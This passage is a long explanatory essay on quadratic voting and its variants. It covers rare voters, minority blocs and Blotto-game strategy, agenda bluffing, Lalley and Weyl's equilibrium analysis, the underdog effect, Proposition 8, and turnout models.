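| No more than 2 votes on any question | 2 | 1 | 2 times as large |
| QV plus one ordinary vote on every question | 5 | 2 | 2.5 times as large |
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | Equal |

Each change reduces the rare voter's advantage by lowering the stake at which she gets the right weight. So they are all improvements if most rare voters are like the cottage owner, and mistakes if most are like the nurse.

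*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* favours smaller pools as the remedy. It suggests letting people use QV to divide their weight among a few related topics they can be expected to know about, and calls the same freedom over a large number of mostly unfamiliar options extremely dangerous. With four questions in a pool, nobody can cast more than twice as many votes on one question as someone who spreads her credits evenly. The drawback is that a resident who cares about buses but not schools can move credits between bus questions but not from schools to buses.

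Expiry dates divide the pool by time instead of by topic. If credits last for three elections instead of nine, a saver can cast at most 1.7 votes instead of three. Credits could also lose value gradually. If every balance shrank by a tenth before each new grant, nobody could accumulate more than ten grants' worth, enough for about 3.2 times a regular's votes, however long she stayed away.

However, a deadline encourages voters to spend leftover credits on the last question before it, even if they barely care about the outcome. A voter who can save credits has some reason to hold them back in case something more important comes up, but that reason disappears when the credits are about to expire. If credits expired after every question, everyone who turned up would have equal weight, as under one person, one vote.

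A cap on votes per question is simpler. One commenter on Landsburg's post compared a party with a large balance of credits to a poker player who can outbid the whole table, and wondered about adopting the maximum bid that many poker tables use. A limit of two votes per question would halve the rare voter's advantage, but it would also restrict regular voters with one strong concern. Without the limit, a regular voter who cares four times as much about one question as about each of the other fifteen would cast 2.9 votes on it.

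If people can cast only whole votes, a very small budget has the same effect as a cap on votes per question. With three credits, nobody has the four needed to cast two votes on one question, so the rare voter casts one vote and a regular voter casts one on each of three questions. Georgescu and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where everyone has a single credit, the system becomes one person, one vote, with each person choosing which election to vote in.

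The last design gives everyone an ordinary vote on every question, with credits for extra votes on top. In Casella and Sanchez's simulations, adding ordinary votes reduced minority victories with little effect on average welfare. They argue that, if extra votes always have the same chance of mattering, ordinary votes change neither how people spend their credits nor how efficient the system is. The first claim is right, since ordinary votes use no credits, but the second is not always right. If ten people with a stake of 2 cast two votes each for a proposal, and sixteen people with a stake of 1 cast one vote each against it, the proposal passes by 20 to 16, as it should. With an ordinary vote for everyone, it fails by 32 to 30.

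If a town gave people credits only for the questions they vote on, a rare voter could still concentrate her credits on one question. If she voted only on that question, she would have one credit and one vote, like a regular voter. But a tenth of a vote uses only a hundredth of a credit. She could cast a tenth of a vote on each of the fifteen questions she doesn't care about, using 0.15 credits in all, collect fifteen extra credits, and still cast 3.98 votes on the one she cares about.

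## Minority blocs that save their votes for a few bills

A party in a legislature may care about every bill but save its credits to win a few. LessWrong's *Voting Theory* index includes a March 2021 question in which the user abramdemski imagines such a legislature, made up of 50 Morlocks and 50 Eloi, the two peoples of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. The Morlocks, who run the machinery, want a bill on workers' rights. The Eloi want a ban on cannibalism because the Morlocks enjoy eating them. Each side gains 10 from its own bill and loses 1 from the other side's. Under one person, one vote, both bills tie and fail, although passing both would leave each side 9 better off.

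Adding a 101st member, the Time Traveler, makes things worse. If he joins the Eloi, they win every vote and the Morlocks lose everything, which abramdemski regards as too little influence for a minority of nearly half. If he stays independent, he can pass both bills and demand in exchange the forced interbreeding of the two peoples, which everyone else would hate. In that case a minority of one has too much influence, even though all members have equal votes.

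One proposal in the post is a voting currency that gives each legislator 1,000 votes per term to put on bills in any number, which is linear pricing. The Morlocks could let the cannibalism ban through and save their votes for workers' rights. QV, which the post considers next, also solves this example. If legislators cast votes in proportion to their stakes, they cast ten on their own bill for every one against the other, so both bills pass by 500 to 50 and the Time Traveler has nothing to sell.

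But abramdemski came to think that all the mechanisms in the post were probably worse than ordinary legislative voting. One problem is that the two sides could take turns repealing each other's laws until they ran out of votes. The post suggests that a bill should not be able to overturn one that passed with more votes. Someone objected in a reply that a later bill could leave the law standing but make it useless, for instance by moving its enforcement money elsewhere.

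Another objection is that people buy fewer votes when they expect to lose. One reply suggested refunding losers' credits so that only winners pay. abramdemski concluded that this could restore votes in proportion to stakes if an option's chance of tying for first place is proportional to its chance of winning. That condition can't hold for a yes-or-no bill, where a tie is equally likely for both sides. A voter with chance q of winning, and so of paying, buys roughly pu/2q votes. If one side has a 10 percent chance of winning and the other 90 percent, the likely losers buy nine times as many votes for the same stake. The refund would therefore heavily subsidize minority blocs.

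### A bloc facing a majority that never adapts

Suppose a majority of 60 legislators and a minority of 30 disagree about every bill in a session of 100 bills. Each legislator receives 100 credits and cares equally about every bill. The majority spreads its credits evenly and casts 60 votes on each bill. If the minority did the same, it would lose every bill by 60 to 30. If it concentrates on 24 bills instead, each member spends 4.17 credits and casts 2.04 votes on each of them, and the minority wins those bills by 61.2 votes to 60, while spreading its credits over 25 bills would only produce ties.

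More generally, let the minority be a share x of the legislature and let it concentrate on a fraction f of the bills. Each member has 1/f credits for each targeted bill, and so casts 1/√f votes where a member of the majority casts one. The bloc wins when x/√f is greater than 1 − x, which means that

f < (x/(1 − x))².

Under linear pricing each member casts 1/f votes, and the limit is x/(1 − x).

| Minority's share of seats | Bills won, one person, one vote | Bills won, QV | Bills won, linear pricing |
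|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | up to 1.2% | up to 11% |
| One third | 0 | up to 25% | up to 50% |
| 38.2% | 0 | up to 38.2% | up to 61.8% |
| 49% | 0 | up to 92% | up to 96% |

Under linear pricing, every minority can win a larger share of bills than its share of seats. Under QV, the two shares are equal when (x/(1 − x))² = x, where x is the bloc's share of seats, or at 38.2 percent. Smaller blocs win less than their share and larger ones win more. The small, single-minded faction that critics of QV tend to worry about does badly in this model. A 10 percent bloc wins nothing unless the session has more than 81 bills, because each member needs more than nine votes on a bill to match nine opponents. The party with 49 percent of the seats gains most, going from no victories to nearly all.

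One reply to abramdemski gave the example of the Swedish People's Party of Finland, which held about 10 of the 200 seats in parliament but, according to the reply, sat in every government from 1979 to 2015. The party wanted to protect Swedish as the country's second official language and would cooperate on almost anything else in return. In the model, a bloc with 5 percent of the seats wins one bill in 361. The comparison is loose, because the Finnish party had partners and the bloc in the model faces a united majority. Still, a small group can get much more from bargaining under equal votes than from saving credits alone.

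If votes should be proportional to stakes, all the bloc's victories in the model are mistakes. Everyone cares equally about every bill, so the majority of 60 loses twice as much as the minority of 30 gains. The bloc's victories would be justified only if its members cared more than twice as much as their opponents about the bills they targeted. Nothing in the model ensures this, since the bloc could pick its 24 bills at random.

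*Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) studies a similar situation and defends minority victories on grounds of fairness. It argues that a society that cares about equality should value a group's first few victories more than its later ones. Suppose there are four bills, and each legislator's well-being is the square root of the number of bills she wins. If the majority of 60 wins all four, total well-being is 120. If it wins three and the minority of 30 wins one, the total is about 134, and if they win two each, it is about 127. Total well-being is highest when the minority wins one bill, even though no bill matters more to its members than to the majority's.

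### When both sides choose where to concentrate

This model rests on the weak premise that the majority never adapts. The majority spends 76 of its 100 credits per member on bills that nobody contests. If it knew which 24 bills the bloc was targeting, it could win them all by spending slightly more than 25 credits per member on them, about one more than it already does. So the bloc has to hide its targets and make the majority guess which bills they are.

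This is a Colonel Blotto game, in which two rivals divide their forces over several fields and the larger force wins each field. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, but Brian Roberson did not solve it for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fields until 2006. Both sides randomise, because an opponent who guessed a fixed plan could exploit it. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for a closely related game in which forces need to stay within budget only on average. If the weaker side has forces X and the stronger has Y, the weaker wins X/(2Y) of the total value. This formula approximates the original game well when there are ten or more fields.

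Under linear pricing, the forces are votes, and the ratio X/Y is x/(1 − x). Under QV, the forces can be squared votes. The square of a party's votes on a bill equals the square of its membership times the credits each member spends there. These squares add up to a fixed total over the session, whereas the total number of votes depends on how the party spreads its credits. The side with more votes on a bill also has the larger square, so comparing squares gives the same winner. The ratio of forces is therefore (x/(1 − x))², and the minority wins a share of the bills equal to half that ratio.

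| Minority's share of seats | Bills won, QV | Bills won, linear pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| One third | 12.5% | 25% |
| 38.2% | 19% | 31% |
| 49% | 46% | 48% |

Once the majority plays well, the minority's winnings fall by half under both rules. QV's break-even point rises from 38.2 percent to 50 percent, and every minority wins less than its share of seats, even under linear pricing. QV then gives a disciplined bloc too little if blocs should win in proportion to their numbers.

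Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, describe how each side should play when budgets are not too unequal. In the legislature of 90, the minority of 30 should ignore three quarters of the bills, chosen at random, and spend a random amount between 0 and 8 credits per member on each of the others. The majority should spend a random amount between 0 and 2 credits per member on every bill. At the top of these ranges, the two sides cast the same number of votes. Each side is equally likely to win a bill the minority contests, so the minority wins an eighth of all bills, or 12.5 percent. This requires at least eight bills. With six, the minority's share drops to about 11 percent, and with three, the majority can spend enough on every bill to win them all.

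These results assume that unspent credits are worthless. Roberson and Kvasov also study the case where leftover resources keep their value, as credits would if legislators could carry them into the next session. The stronger side may then not spend its whole budget, which helps the weaker side. If both sides' budgets exceed what the contests are worth to them, each side wins half the contests, however unequal the budgets. Under QV, the smaller party would still win fewer than half, because its members have to spend more credits to cast the same total number of votes. But letting the majority save credits makes it easier for a bloc to win bills that the majority considers minor.

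### Storable votes in the laboratory

Legislators decide individually how to vote, so Casella and colleagues analysed a Blotto game in which each member chooses separately where to put her votes. Under their voting rule, storable votes, everyone gets as many votes as there are issues and may put any number of them on one issue, as under linear pricing. They proved that when the majority outnumbers the minority by less than the number of issues, the minority can expect to win sometimes in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody would gain by changing her own plan). Poor coordination can even leave the majority worse off than the minority. With five voters against four on three issues, there is an equilibrium in which the majority puts all its votes on one issue and the minority wins the other two. No single member of the majority can win another issue by moving her three votes. Casella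 and colleagues doubt that groups would often reach this equilibrium, since doing so takes a lot of coordination.

In an experiment, 135 Columbia University students played the game by putting coloured balls into four urns, earning points for each urn where their colour was in the majority. Minorities of one against two, or two against four, won about a quarter of the urns, and minorities of two against three won about a third, almost exactly the shares that the Blotto formula gives for linear pricing. The students' strategies were often quite different from the theoretical ones, but nearly all the minority players understood that they had to concentrate their balls and be unpredictable. Majority players wavered between covering every urn and trying to guess the minority's targets. Even if they had responded perfectly to the minority's play, the minority would still have won between 16 and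 28 percent of the urns, depending on the treatment.

Casella and colleagues conclude that storable votes protect minorities even when people make strategic mistakes. Letting teammates chat before each round made little difference to the minority's results, but it would probably matter much more under QV. Suppose each of the 30 minority members independently picks 24 bills at random. About seven members will pick any given bill. Under linear pricing they cast an average of 30 votes on it, the same as if everyone had spread her votes evenly, and sometimes enough members will happen to pick the same bill to win. Under QV they cast only about 15, half of what the minority would cast by spreading evenly, against the majority's 60. A bloc therefore gains from concentrating under QV only if its members pick the same bills. Parties with whips can arrange this, but a scattered minority in a large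 electorate would find it hard.

### Who writes the agenda

The worst flaw in a voting currency, abramdemski thought, was that someone could introduce bills just to make opponents spend votes. In abramdemski's example, the Morlocks keep proposing a Food Bill that would let them eat all the Eloi. The Eloi don't know how many votes the Morlocks will cast, so they have to spend heavily against the bill each time, while the Morlocks spend nothing. When the Eloi run out of votes, the Morlocks can pass whatever they like. abramdemski wrote that QV has the same flaw.

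In the bloc model, a majority that wants to be certain of defeating a bloc that might put all its credits on a single bill has to spend a fraction (x/(1 − x))² of its own credits, where x is the minority's share of voters. Against a one-third minority, each bluff uses up 25 of each majority member's 100 credits, so four bluffs would exhaust them. A 10 percent minority would need 81 bluffs. Under linear pricing, the one-third minority would need only two. QV therefore makes bluffing much harder for small groups but does little to stop groups nearly as large as the majority. For example, 50 Morlocks could make 51 Eloi spend 96 percent of their credits on the first Food Bill. A legislature could weaken the tactic by requiring a bill's sponsors to commit credits to it when they introduce it.

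The majority can use the same tactic with more force. If 60 legislators spend 25 credits each on repealing a law that the other 30 strongly support, the 30 have to spend all their credits to force a tie. One reply to the post noted that the majority party or coalition usually controls the agenda. Its author suggested having the legislature elect an agenda-setter by a method that favours moderates. Another reply pointed out that whoever groups the questions can also tilt the result, by splitting what one side wants into many small bills and combining what the other side wants into a few large ones. If the majority in the legislature of 90 never adapts, the bloc can easily defeat its whole programme when that is one bill among a hundred, but can stop less than a quarter of it when it is spread over all hundred.

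In public votes, a crowded ballot could let extreme proposals through even without a bluff. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that voters might set a budget for the whole ballot, perhaps $10 or $50, and spend nothing on most items, especially those near the end. If a few extreme proposals got onto the ballot, nearly everyone might avoid spending money on them, and a small committed group could pass one. Alternatively, voters might spend so much on defeating these proposals that they had little left for the main questions. Kaplow and Kominers call deliberately crowding the ballot this way "ballot cramming". They say they are speculating, since nobody had evidence about how people would behave on such ballots.

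Kaplow and Kominers also explain why the standard theory doesn't predict this. If voters were perfectly rational, everyone who opposed a fringe proposal would cast a tiny fraction of a vote against it, and the fractions would add up. Suppose 30 zealots in a town of 10,000 each spend 16 credits on a proposal, casting 120 votes in total. The other 9,970 residents could defeat it by casting a little over 0.012 votes each, which takes less than 0.0002 credits per person. But they expect people to round such amounts down to zero. If residents can cast only whole votes, 121 of them must each spend a credit, and everyone has a reason to leave it to someone else.

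Adding an ordinary vote for everyone, which reduces a rare voter's advantage, would also largely solve this problem. The zealots would then have 150 votes, and the proposal would fail if at least 151 other residents voted "no" with their ordinary votes, which use no credits. But the ordinary votes would also make it harder for a bloc to win the bills it cares most about. In the legislature of 90, the minority would start each bill 30 votes behind, and it could win at most 11 of the 100 bills, instead of 24, from a majority that spreads its credits evenly.

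## Intense minorities in a single vote

If a town votes on only one proposal, a bloc has no other questions to save votes from. Suppose everybody takes part and people buy votes with money. A voter with a stake of u buys pu/2 votes, where p is her pivotality, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. If p is the same for everyone, an intense minority gets exactly the influence its stakes justify. It can get too much only if its members think their votes are more likely to change the outcome than other people think theirs are.

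In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl work out who has reason to think so. Their model gives each of N voters a stake, for or against, drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. Each voter knows only her own stake, which reveals nothing about anyone else's. Stakes have a maximum on each side, and people can buy fractions of a vote. Lalley and Weyl look for equilibria and judge them by their expected inefficiency, the expected share of achievable welfare lost because the wrong side wins. It runs from 0, if the right side always wins, to 1, if the wrong side always does.

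### When the two sides are balanced

In the simplest case, gains and losses cancel out on average, so nobody can predict the winner. Lalley and Weyl think this may happen when two candidates compete for an office, since the candidates can adjust their positions until support is about even. They prove that in this case, everyone in a large electorate buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their stake. Expected inefficiency shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

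How many votes people buy depends on how close they expect the result to be. If everyone buys more votes per dollar at stake, margins get wider, ties get rarer, and each vote is less worth buying. Suppose the town has 10,000 voters, stakes have a standard deviation of $1,000, and people buy b votes per dollar at stake. The margin is typically around b × 1,000 × √10,000, or 100,000b votes. The chance that one more vote changes the result is about 0.4/(100,000b), where 0.4 is the approximate height of a bell curve at its centre. Since b is half of that chance, b is about 0.0014. Someone with $1,000 at stake buys 1.4 votes for $2. In a country of 100 million voters, the same person would buy 0.14 of a vote for two cents, because purchases fall with the fourth root of the number of voters.

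A resident with $10,000 at stake buys 14 votes in the town, ten times as many as a resident with $1,000 at stake. The typical margin is about 140 votes, so she is unlikely to decide the result by herself.

If anything, the most intense voters buy slightly too few votes in a balanced contest. Buying many votes pushes the total away from a tie, which makes each further vote less likely to change the outcome. A resident with $100,000 at stake would buy about 106 votes, rather than the 141 that would be proportional to their stake.

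In a 2015 draft of *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl estimate that expected inefficiency is roughly the squared skewness of the stakes divided by 16N, where N is the number of voters. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is large when a small group on one side cares far more than anyone else. They apply the estimate to a vote on same-sex marriage modelled on California's, with other voters' opinions adjusted so that total stakes balance. Expected inefficiency is 4.5 percent with 101 voters and 0.0045 percent with 100,001. All of it comes from same-sex marriage losing too often, which hurts the intense minority. Lalley and Weyl have proved that the inefficiency vanishes in large electorates, but the rate in this estimate is a conjecture.

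### One person against everyone else

Most proposals aren't balanced. Suppose the 10,000 residents would gain $50 each on average from a new bridge, and the most that anyone could lose is $10,000. The bridge is worth about $500,000 to the town, and everybody knows it. Supporters would still have reason to buy votes, because if they bought almost none, one opponent could defeat the bridge for a few dollars.

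Supporters therefore need some lead, and the largest possible loss determines its size. An opponent who would lose $10,000 is willing to pay up to that amount to reverse the result, enough to buy 100 votes. If the supporters' lead were only 10 votes, anyone who stood to lose more than about $100 could profitably overturn it, and the town would have many such people. If the lead were 200 votes, overturning it would cost $40,000 and nobody would try. The result would then be certain, so no single vote would matter, and supporters would buy fewer votes until the lead shrank. The lead settles at about 100 votes, where only someone facing nearly the largest possible loss would gain by overturning the result.

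Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist, although her views may be moderate and she may simply have a house in the path of the bridge. They call everyone else a moderate, and moderates buy votes in proportion to their stakes. A resident who gains $50 buys a hundredth of a vote for a hundredth of a cent, and one who would lose $9,000 buys about 1.8 votes. An extremist who would lose only slightly more buys about 100 votes.

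The critics' objection is strongest in this case. If there is an extremist, she defeats a bridge proposal worth half a million dollars to her neighbours, and each of them gets $1 from the refund of her payment. This mistake would never happen under majority rule if most residents want the bridge.

What saves QV is that extremists are rare. Call the chance that the town contains one q. A moderate's vote matters only if an extremist exists, whereas an extremist knows that one does, so her pivotality is 1/q times a moderate's. With an average gain of m, the moderates' lead is proportional to Nm, and the extremist's purchase is proportional to L/q, where L is her loss. The two have to be about equal, which gives

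q = L/(Nm).

In the town, q is $10,000 divided by $500,000, or 2 percent. In a city of a million people with the same stakes, it is 0.02 percent.

Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance of an extremist shrinks like 1/N. The argument above is only a rough one, but it gives the size of the chance as well as its rate. Expected inefficiency falls at the same rate, and Lalley and Weyl note in their 2018 article that markets for private goods also approach efficiency at this rate as competition grows. The expected loss in dollars, however, does not shrink. It is $10,000 in both the town (2 percent of $500,000) and the city (0.02 percent of $50 million), which comes to a dollar per person in the town and a cent per person in the city.

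### What the result depends on

The limit on stakes matters. Suppose there is no maximum, and the chance that a person's stake exceeds s falls like 1/s³, which Lalley and Weyl consider a reasonable approximation to the spread of American incomes. The chance that somebody among N people has a stake above s is then proportional to N/s³. At the stake needed to be an extremist, this chance must also equal s/(Nm), by the formula for q. Setting the two equal shows that this stake grows like √N, while the chance that an extremist exists shrinks only like 1/√N. A town 100 times as large therefore still has a tenth of the chance of having one. Lalley and Weyl put expected inefficiency at several percentage points even with many thousands of voters, and think it becomes negligible once there are millions. This calculation, which is also heuristic, suggests that QV with money is most exposed to extremists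 in mid-sized electorates that include a few very rich people.

The theorems also require a large electorate. Posner and Weyl describe how QV can err in either direction in a small group with a few moderate voters on one side and one extreme voter on the other. The moderates assume everyone is moderate, and only the extreme voter knows otherwise. If she cares more than all the others combined, she thinks a tie is less likely than they do, buys too few votes, and may lose when she should win. If she cares less than the others combined, they may expect an easy victory and buy too few votes, and she can win when she should lose. Lalley and Weyl's estimates are almost useless for groups of fewer than about 50, though computed equilibria for small groups suggest losses of a few percent at most.

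People must also know the distribution of stakes, and stakes must be independent. These assumptions allow for intense minorities, since the distribution may include a group, say 4 percent of voters, who care far more than anyone else. But they rule out uncertainty about whether that group is 2 percent or 8 percent of voters, shifts in feeling that change many people's stakes together, and groups that agree to buy votes jointly.

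With these two assumptions, a large electorate hardly needs to vote. If stakes in the bridge have a standard deviation of $500, the average over 10,000 residents will almost always fall within $15 of $50, so everyone knows beforehand that the bridge is worth building. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, concedes that this seems unrealistic and makes the problem somewhat trivial. He considers having an official adopt any proposal whose average stake is positive, but rejects the idea because whoever determines the average could easily abuse that power.

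Finally, people have to behave as the equilibrium requires. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argue that equilibrium play is so complex that actual votes may depart from it dramatically, and that social and psychological forces would mostly determine the result. The bridge example supports their argument. In equilibrium, people buy hundredths of a vote, and supporters build up a combined lead of about 100 votes, neither many more nor many fewer. If people round a hundredth of a vote down to zero, an opponent can defeat the bridge for $1. If everybody buys one vote out of habit, and 6,000 people are in favour and 4,000 against, an extremist would have to spend $4 million to defeat it.

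Weyl expects people to err towards buying too many votes, because they turn out in large numbers for ordinary elections, where one vote almost never matters. In his analysis, voters who overestimate their chance of deciding the outcome and voters who enjoy expressing their views both buy more votes than they would in equilibrium, which makes it harder for an extremist to swing the result. If the bridge's supporters and opponents all bought ten times as many votes, the lead would be 1,000 and overturning it would cost $1 million.

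The same mistakes do more harm when the sides are balanced, because people who misjudge their chances by different amounts add noise to the total. Weyl's formula gives an expected inefficiency of 10 percent when the standard deviation of the errors is three quarters of their mean, however many people vote. Majority rule is equally inefficient when stakes follow a bell curve centred on zero. This noise doesn't favour intense minorities, as long as they are no more prone to error than anyone else.

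### When nobody knows how large each side is

Weyl drops the unrealistic assumption that voters know how many others agree with them, which changes the analysis for ordinary voters as well as for extremists. Each voter's own opinion is weak evidence of what others think, so supporters of a proposal have a small reason to think it is more popular than opponents do. If most people expect the proposal to pass, its opponents will therefore think the contest is closer than its supporters do. Weyl mentions the American presidential election of 2012, when Republicans thought a close result was more likely than Democrats did.

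Under QV, people buy more votes when they expect a closer contest, because each vote is then more valuable. Supporters of the side expected to lose expect a closer contest than supporters of the favourite do, so they buy more votes per dollar at stake. Weyl takes this underdog effect from D. P. Myatt, who found it in models of ordinary elections where turning out to vote is costly. The favourite is the side expected to have the larger total stakes, so a minority can be the favourite if it cares enough.

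Suppose each supporter of a proposal has R times as much at stake as each opponent, and a share s of voters are supporters. The proposal is worth adopting when sR is greater than 1 − s, that is, when s exceeds 1/(1 + R). Nobody knows s, but everyone expects it to be e on average.

In a large electorate the result depends almost entirely on s, the share of supporters. The proposal passes if s is above some threshold t and fails if it is below. A tie can happen only when s is very close to t, so each voter's pivotality is proportional to the probability she assigns to s being that close. A randomly chosen person is a supporter with probability e on average, but with probability t if s equals t. By Bayes's rule, being a supporter therefore multiplies the probability that s is close to t by t/e, and being an opponent multiplies it by (1 − t)/(1 − e).

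People buy votes in proportion to stake times pivotality. At the threshold the two sides' votes are equal, so

t × R × t/e = (1 − t) × (1 − t)/(1 − e).

Rearranging gives ((1 − t)/t)² = R(1 − e)/e. Call the right-hand side k. It is the intensity ratio multiplied by the expected ratio of opponents to supporters, and the threshold is

t = 1/(1 + √k).

If a proposal's supporters care four times as much as its opponents, it is worth adopting when more than 20 percent of voters support it. Under one person, one vote, it needs 50 percent whatever people expect. The table shows the share it needs under QV.

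| Expected support | Support needed under QV | Votes per supporter for each opponent's vote, at the threshold | When QV gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 6 | Passes with support of 14–20% |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | Never |
| 30% | 25% | 3.1 | Fails with support of 20–25% |
| 50% | 33% | 2 | Fails with support of 20–33% |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | Fails with support of 20–50% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.7 | Fails with support of 20–60% |

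When people expect 10 percent support, the supporters are the underdogs. They cast six votes for every one an opponent casts, although they have only four times as much at stake, so they need too little support to win. The critics are right in this case. When people expect 50 percent support, k is 4 and the supporters are the favourites. They cast only two votes for every one an opponent casts, so they need a third of the voters to win. Even supporters who expect to be a 30 percent minority are favourites, because the two sides' total stakes are equal at 20 percent support. Under QV, an intense minority gets too much influence if people expect it to have less at stake in total than the majority, and too little if they expect it to have more.

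Expressed as odds, the threshold is the geometric mean of the odds at which the proposal deserves to pass and the odds that people expect. If people expect 50 percent support, those are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so the threshold is 1 to 2. If they expect 10 percent, those are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the threshold is 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. The threshold therefore always lies between the deserved level and the expected one. This means an intense minority with too little at stake to deserve a win can't win under QV if it is only as large as people expected. When people expect 10 percent, an undeserved win requires support between about 14 percent and the 20 percent that would justify it.

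The errors also occur when the two sides' total stakes are fairly close, so the losses tend to be small. Suppose people expect 50 percent support on average but think every level from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. QV picks the wrong side 13 percent of the time, with an expected inefficiency of 2.6 percent. Majority rule is wrong 30 percent of the time, with an expected inefficiency of 13 percent. If people instead expect 10 percent support, with a substantial chance of more (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9), QV is wrong 12 percent of the time and majority rule 13 percent. But QV's expected inefficiency is 3 percent and majority rule's is 8 percent, because majority rule also rejects the proposal when 30 or 40 percent of voters support it, and the losses are then much larger.

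Majority rule does better than QV when people care roughly equally. If R is 1, a proposal should pass with 50 percent support, which is what majority rule requires. Under QV, a proposal with expected support of 60 percent needs 55 percent to pass, and one with expected support of ten in eleven needs 76 percent. A minority of a quarter could therefore defeat the second proposal without caring any more than the majority does, but only if support fell far below expectations. With a beta distribution that Weyl uses for this case, support falls in the range where QV gives the wrong result about 6 percent of the time, and expected inefficiency is 3 percent. Among the more than 100 combinations he tried, majority rule sometimes does better when intensities are similar and does much worse when they differ a lot.

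Weyl also considers a vote where stakes follow a bell curve and people are unsure of its centre. In a large electorate, majority rule always chooses correctly because the median voter is on the same side as the average stake. Under QV, the favourite wins only if the average stake in its favour is high enough, and that threshold can be up to half the average people expected. If they expect an average gain of $100 and individual stakes vary widely, the proposal may fail unless the actual average is nearly $50. Weyl puts the worst welfare loss at 2.2 percent, but his formula for this example divides by twice the achievable welfare. Measured like his other figures, the worst loss would be 4.4 percent.

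In all of Weyl's examples, the error disappears as people become more certain of the distribution. A good opinion poll therefore reduces the underdog effect if voters believe it. If everyone knew that support was within a point or two of 10 percent, support would almost never reach 14 percent, and the minority would lose, as it should.

The results about uncertainty are less secure than those about extremists. Weyl calls a result a "claim" if he is at least 90 percent confident he could prove it, and a "conjecture" if his confidence is closer to 75 percent. The existence of the threshold t is a conjecture based on similar models of ordinary elections. If the threshold exists, its formula follows from the algebra above. Weyl found the underdog effect in every example he studied where one side was the favourite, but he could not identify general conditions under which it must occur.

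### The vote on Proposition 8

Weyl applies his method to Proposition 8, the California ban on same-sex marriage, and Posner and Weyl also sketch how QV might have handled it. They assume that the 4 percent of voters who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender all opposed the ban. Among the other voters, supporters outnumbered opponents by 52 percent of the electorate to 44. Posner and Weyl compare the 8 percent who made up this lead with the 4 percent, and guess that the 8 percent would have paid $6,000 each to win and the 4 percent $20,000 each. If everyone thought a vote had a one in a thousand chance of mattering, the 8 percent would buy three votes each and the 4 percent ten, so for every 100 voters the ban would lose by 40 votes to 24. Because the sketch assumes the same chance for everyone, it leaves out the underdog effect.

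In Weyl's calibration, 4 percent of the electorate certainly opposes the ban and would pay $34,000 on average to defeat it. The other 96 percent would pay $5,000 on average, some for the ban and some against. Nobody knows exactly how the 96 percent divide, but people expect 52 percent of the whole electorate to support the ban.

On these figures, the ban would maximise welfare only if about 61.6 percent of voters supported it. To pass, it needs 50 percent under majority rule and, by Weyl's equation, about 56.8 percent under QV. Because people expect support to fall short of 61.6 percent, the ban's supporters are the underdogs, and QV makes it slightly too easy for them to win. QV therefore protects the intense minority a little less than its stakes justify, though far more than majority rule does.

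How much this matters depends on how uncertain people are about support for the ban. If the standard deviation of support is five percentage points, Weyl puts expected inefficiency at 4 percent under QV and 47 percent under majority rule. The ban passes when it shouldn't about 14 percent of the time under QV and 63 percent of the time under majority rule. With a standard deviation of 20 points, expected inefficiency is 1.2 percent under QV and 7 percent under majority rule. The figure for majority rule falls mainly because support is then often far above or below both thresholds, so the two rules agree.

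Majority rule does so badly in this calibration because the 4 percent have nearly seven times as much at stake as everyone else. If they cared no more than other voters, the ban should pass with 50 percent support, so majority rule would be exactly right and QV would require about 51 percent. Unlike majority rule, then, QV adjusts to the true stakes if the guess about them is wrong.

The judgement that the ban should have failed also doesn't depend much on the guess about stakes. With 52 percent support, it holds as long as the 4 percent would have paid more than $10,000 each on average, less than a third of Weyl's figure. But it does depend on the size of the group. If people with $34,000 at stake had made up less than about 0.7 percent of voters, with everyone else's stakes unchanged, the ban would have maximised welfare at 52 percent support. Posner and Weyl accept that QV would not have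 blocked Proposition 8 if the gay and lesbian population had been too small or too poor.

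## Turnout and mobilised groups

The calculations for a single vote assumed that everybody takes part and buys as many votes as their stake justifies. In real elections many people stay at home, and those who vote often belong to churches, parties or campaigns that encourage them. Kaplow and Kominers expect such social forces to matter more than equilibrium play, and they examine how these forces would affect turnout and the number of votes people buy.

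### The decision to vote

They start from a rule for who turns out, which the economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1957 and the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended in 1968. A person votes if

g − c + d > 0.

Here g is her expected gain from possibly changing the outcome, c is the time and trouble of voting, and d is the satisfaction of voting itself, such as from doing her duty or being able to say truthfully that she voted. Under one person, one vote, g is her chance of deciding the result, p, times her stake in it, u. If she has $10,000 at stake and p is one in a million, g is one cent.

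Under QV with money, she buys v = pu/2 votes, as before. Those votes are worth puv, or p²u²/2, to her and cost v², or p²u²/4, which leaves

g = p²u²/4.

Her net gain therefore always equals the amount she spends. In the example, she spends $0.000025 on 0.005 votes, for a net gain of $0.000025. If p were the same under both rules, QV would give her a stronger reason to turn out only if pu were more than 4, which in this example requires a stake of over $4 million.

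The gain from voting under QV is tiny, but it grows faster with intensity than under one person, one vote. A voter with ten times another's stake gains a hundred times as much from voting under QV, rather than ten times as much.

### When only the cost matters

John Ledyard studied a version of this model in 1984 in which nobody gets any satisfaction from voting, so a person votes only if g is larger than c. Few people would vote in a large electorate, but some would, because a single vote matters a great deal when almost nobody else votes. If costs are unrelated to stakes and spread evenly near zero, the share of people who vote is proportional to g.

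In this model, turnout under one person, one vote is proportional to intensity. People who care three times as much are three times as likely to vote, so each side's votes are proportional to its total stake, and the side with the larger total stake wins. One person, one vote therefore gives intensity its proper weight without any price on votes.

QV then counts intensity too heavily. Turnout rises with the square of intensity, because the gain from voting does, and each person who turns out buys votes in proportion to her intensity. The average number of votes per group member, including those who don't vote, therefore rises with the cube of intensity. People who care three times as much are nine times as likely to vote and cast three times as many votes when they do, so they cast 27 times as many on average.

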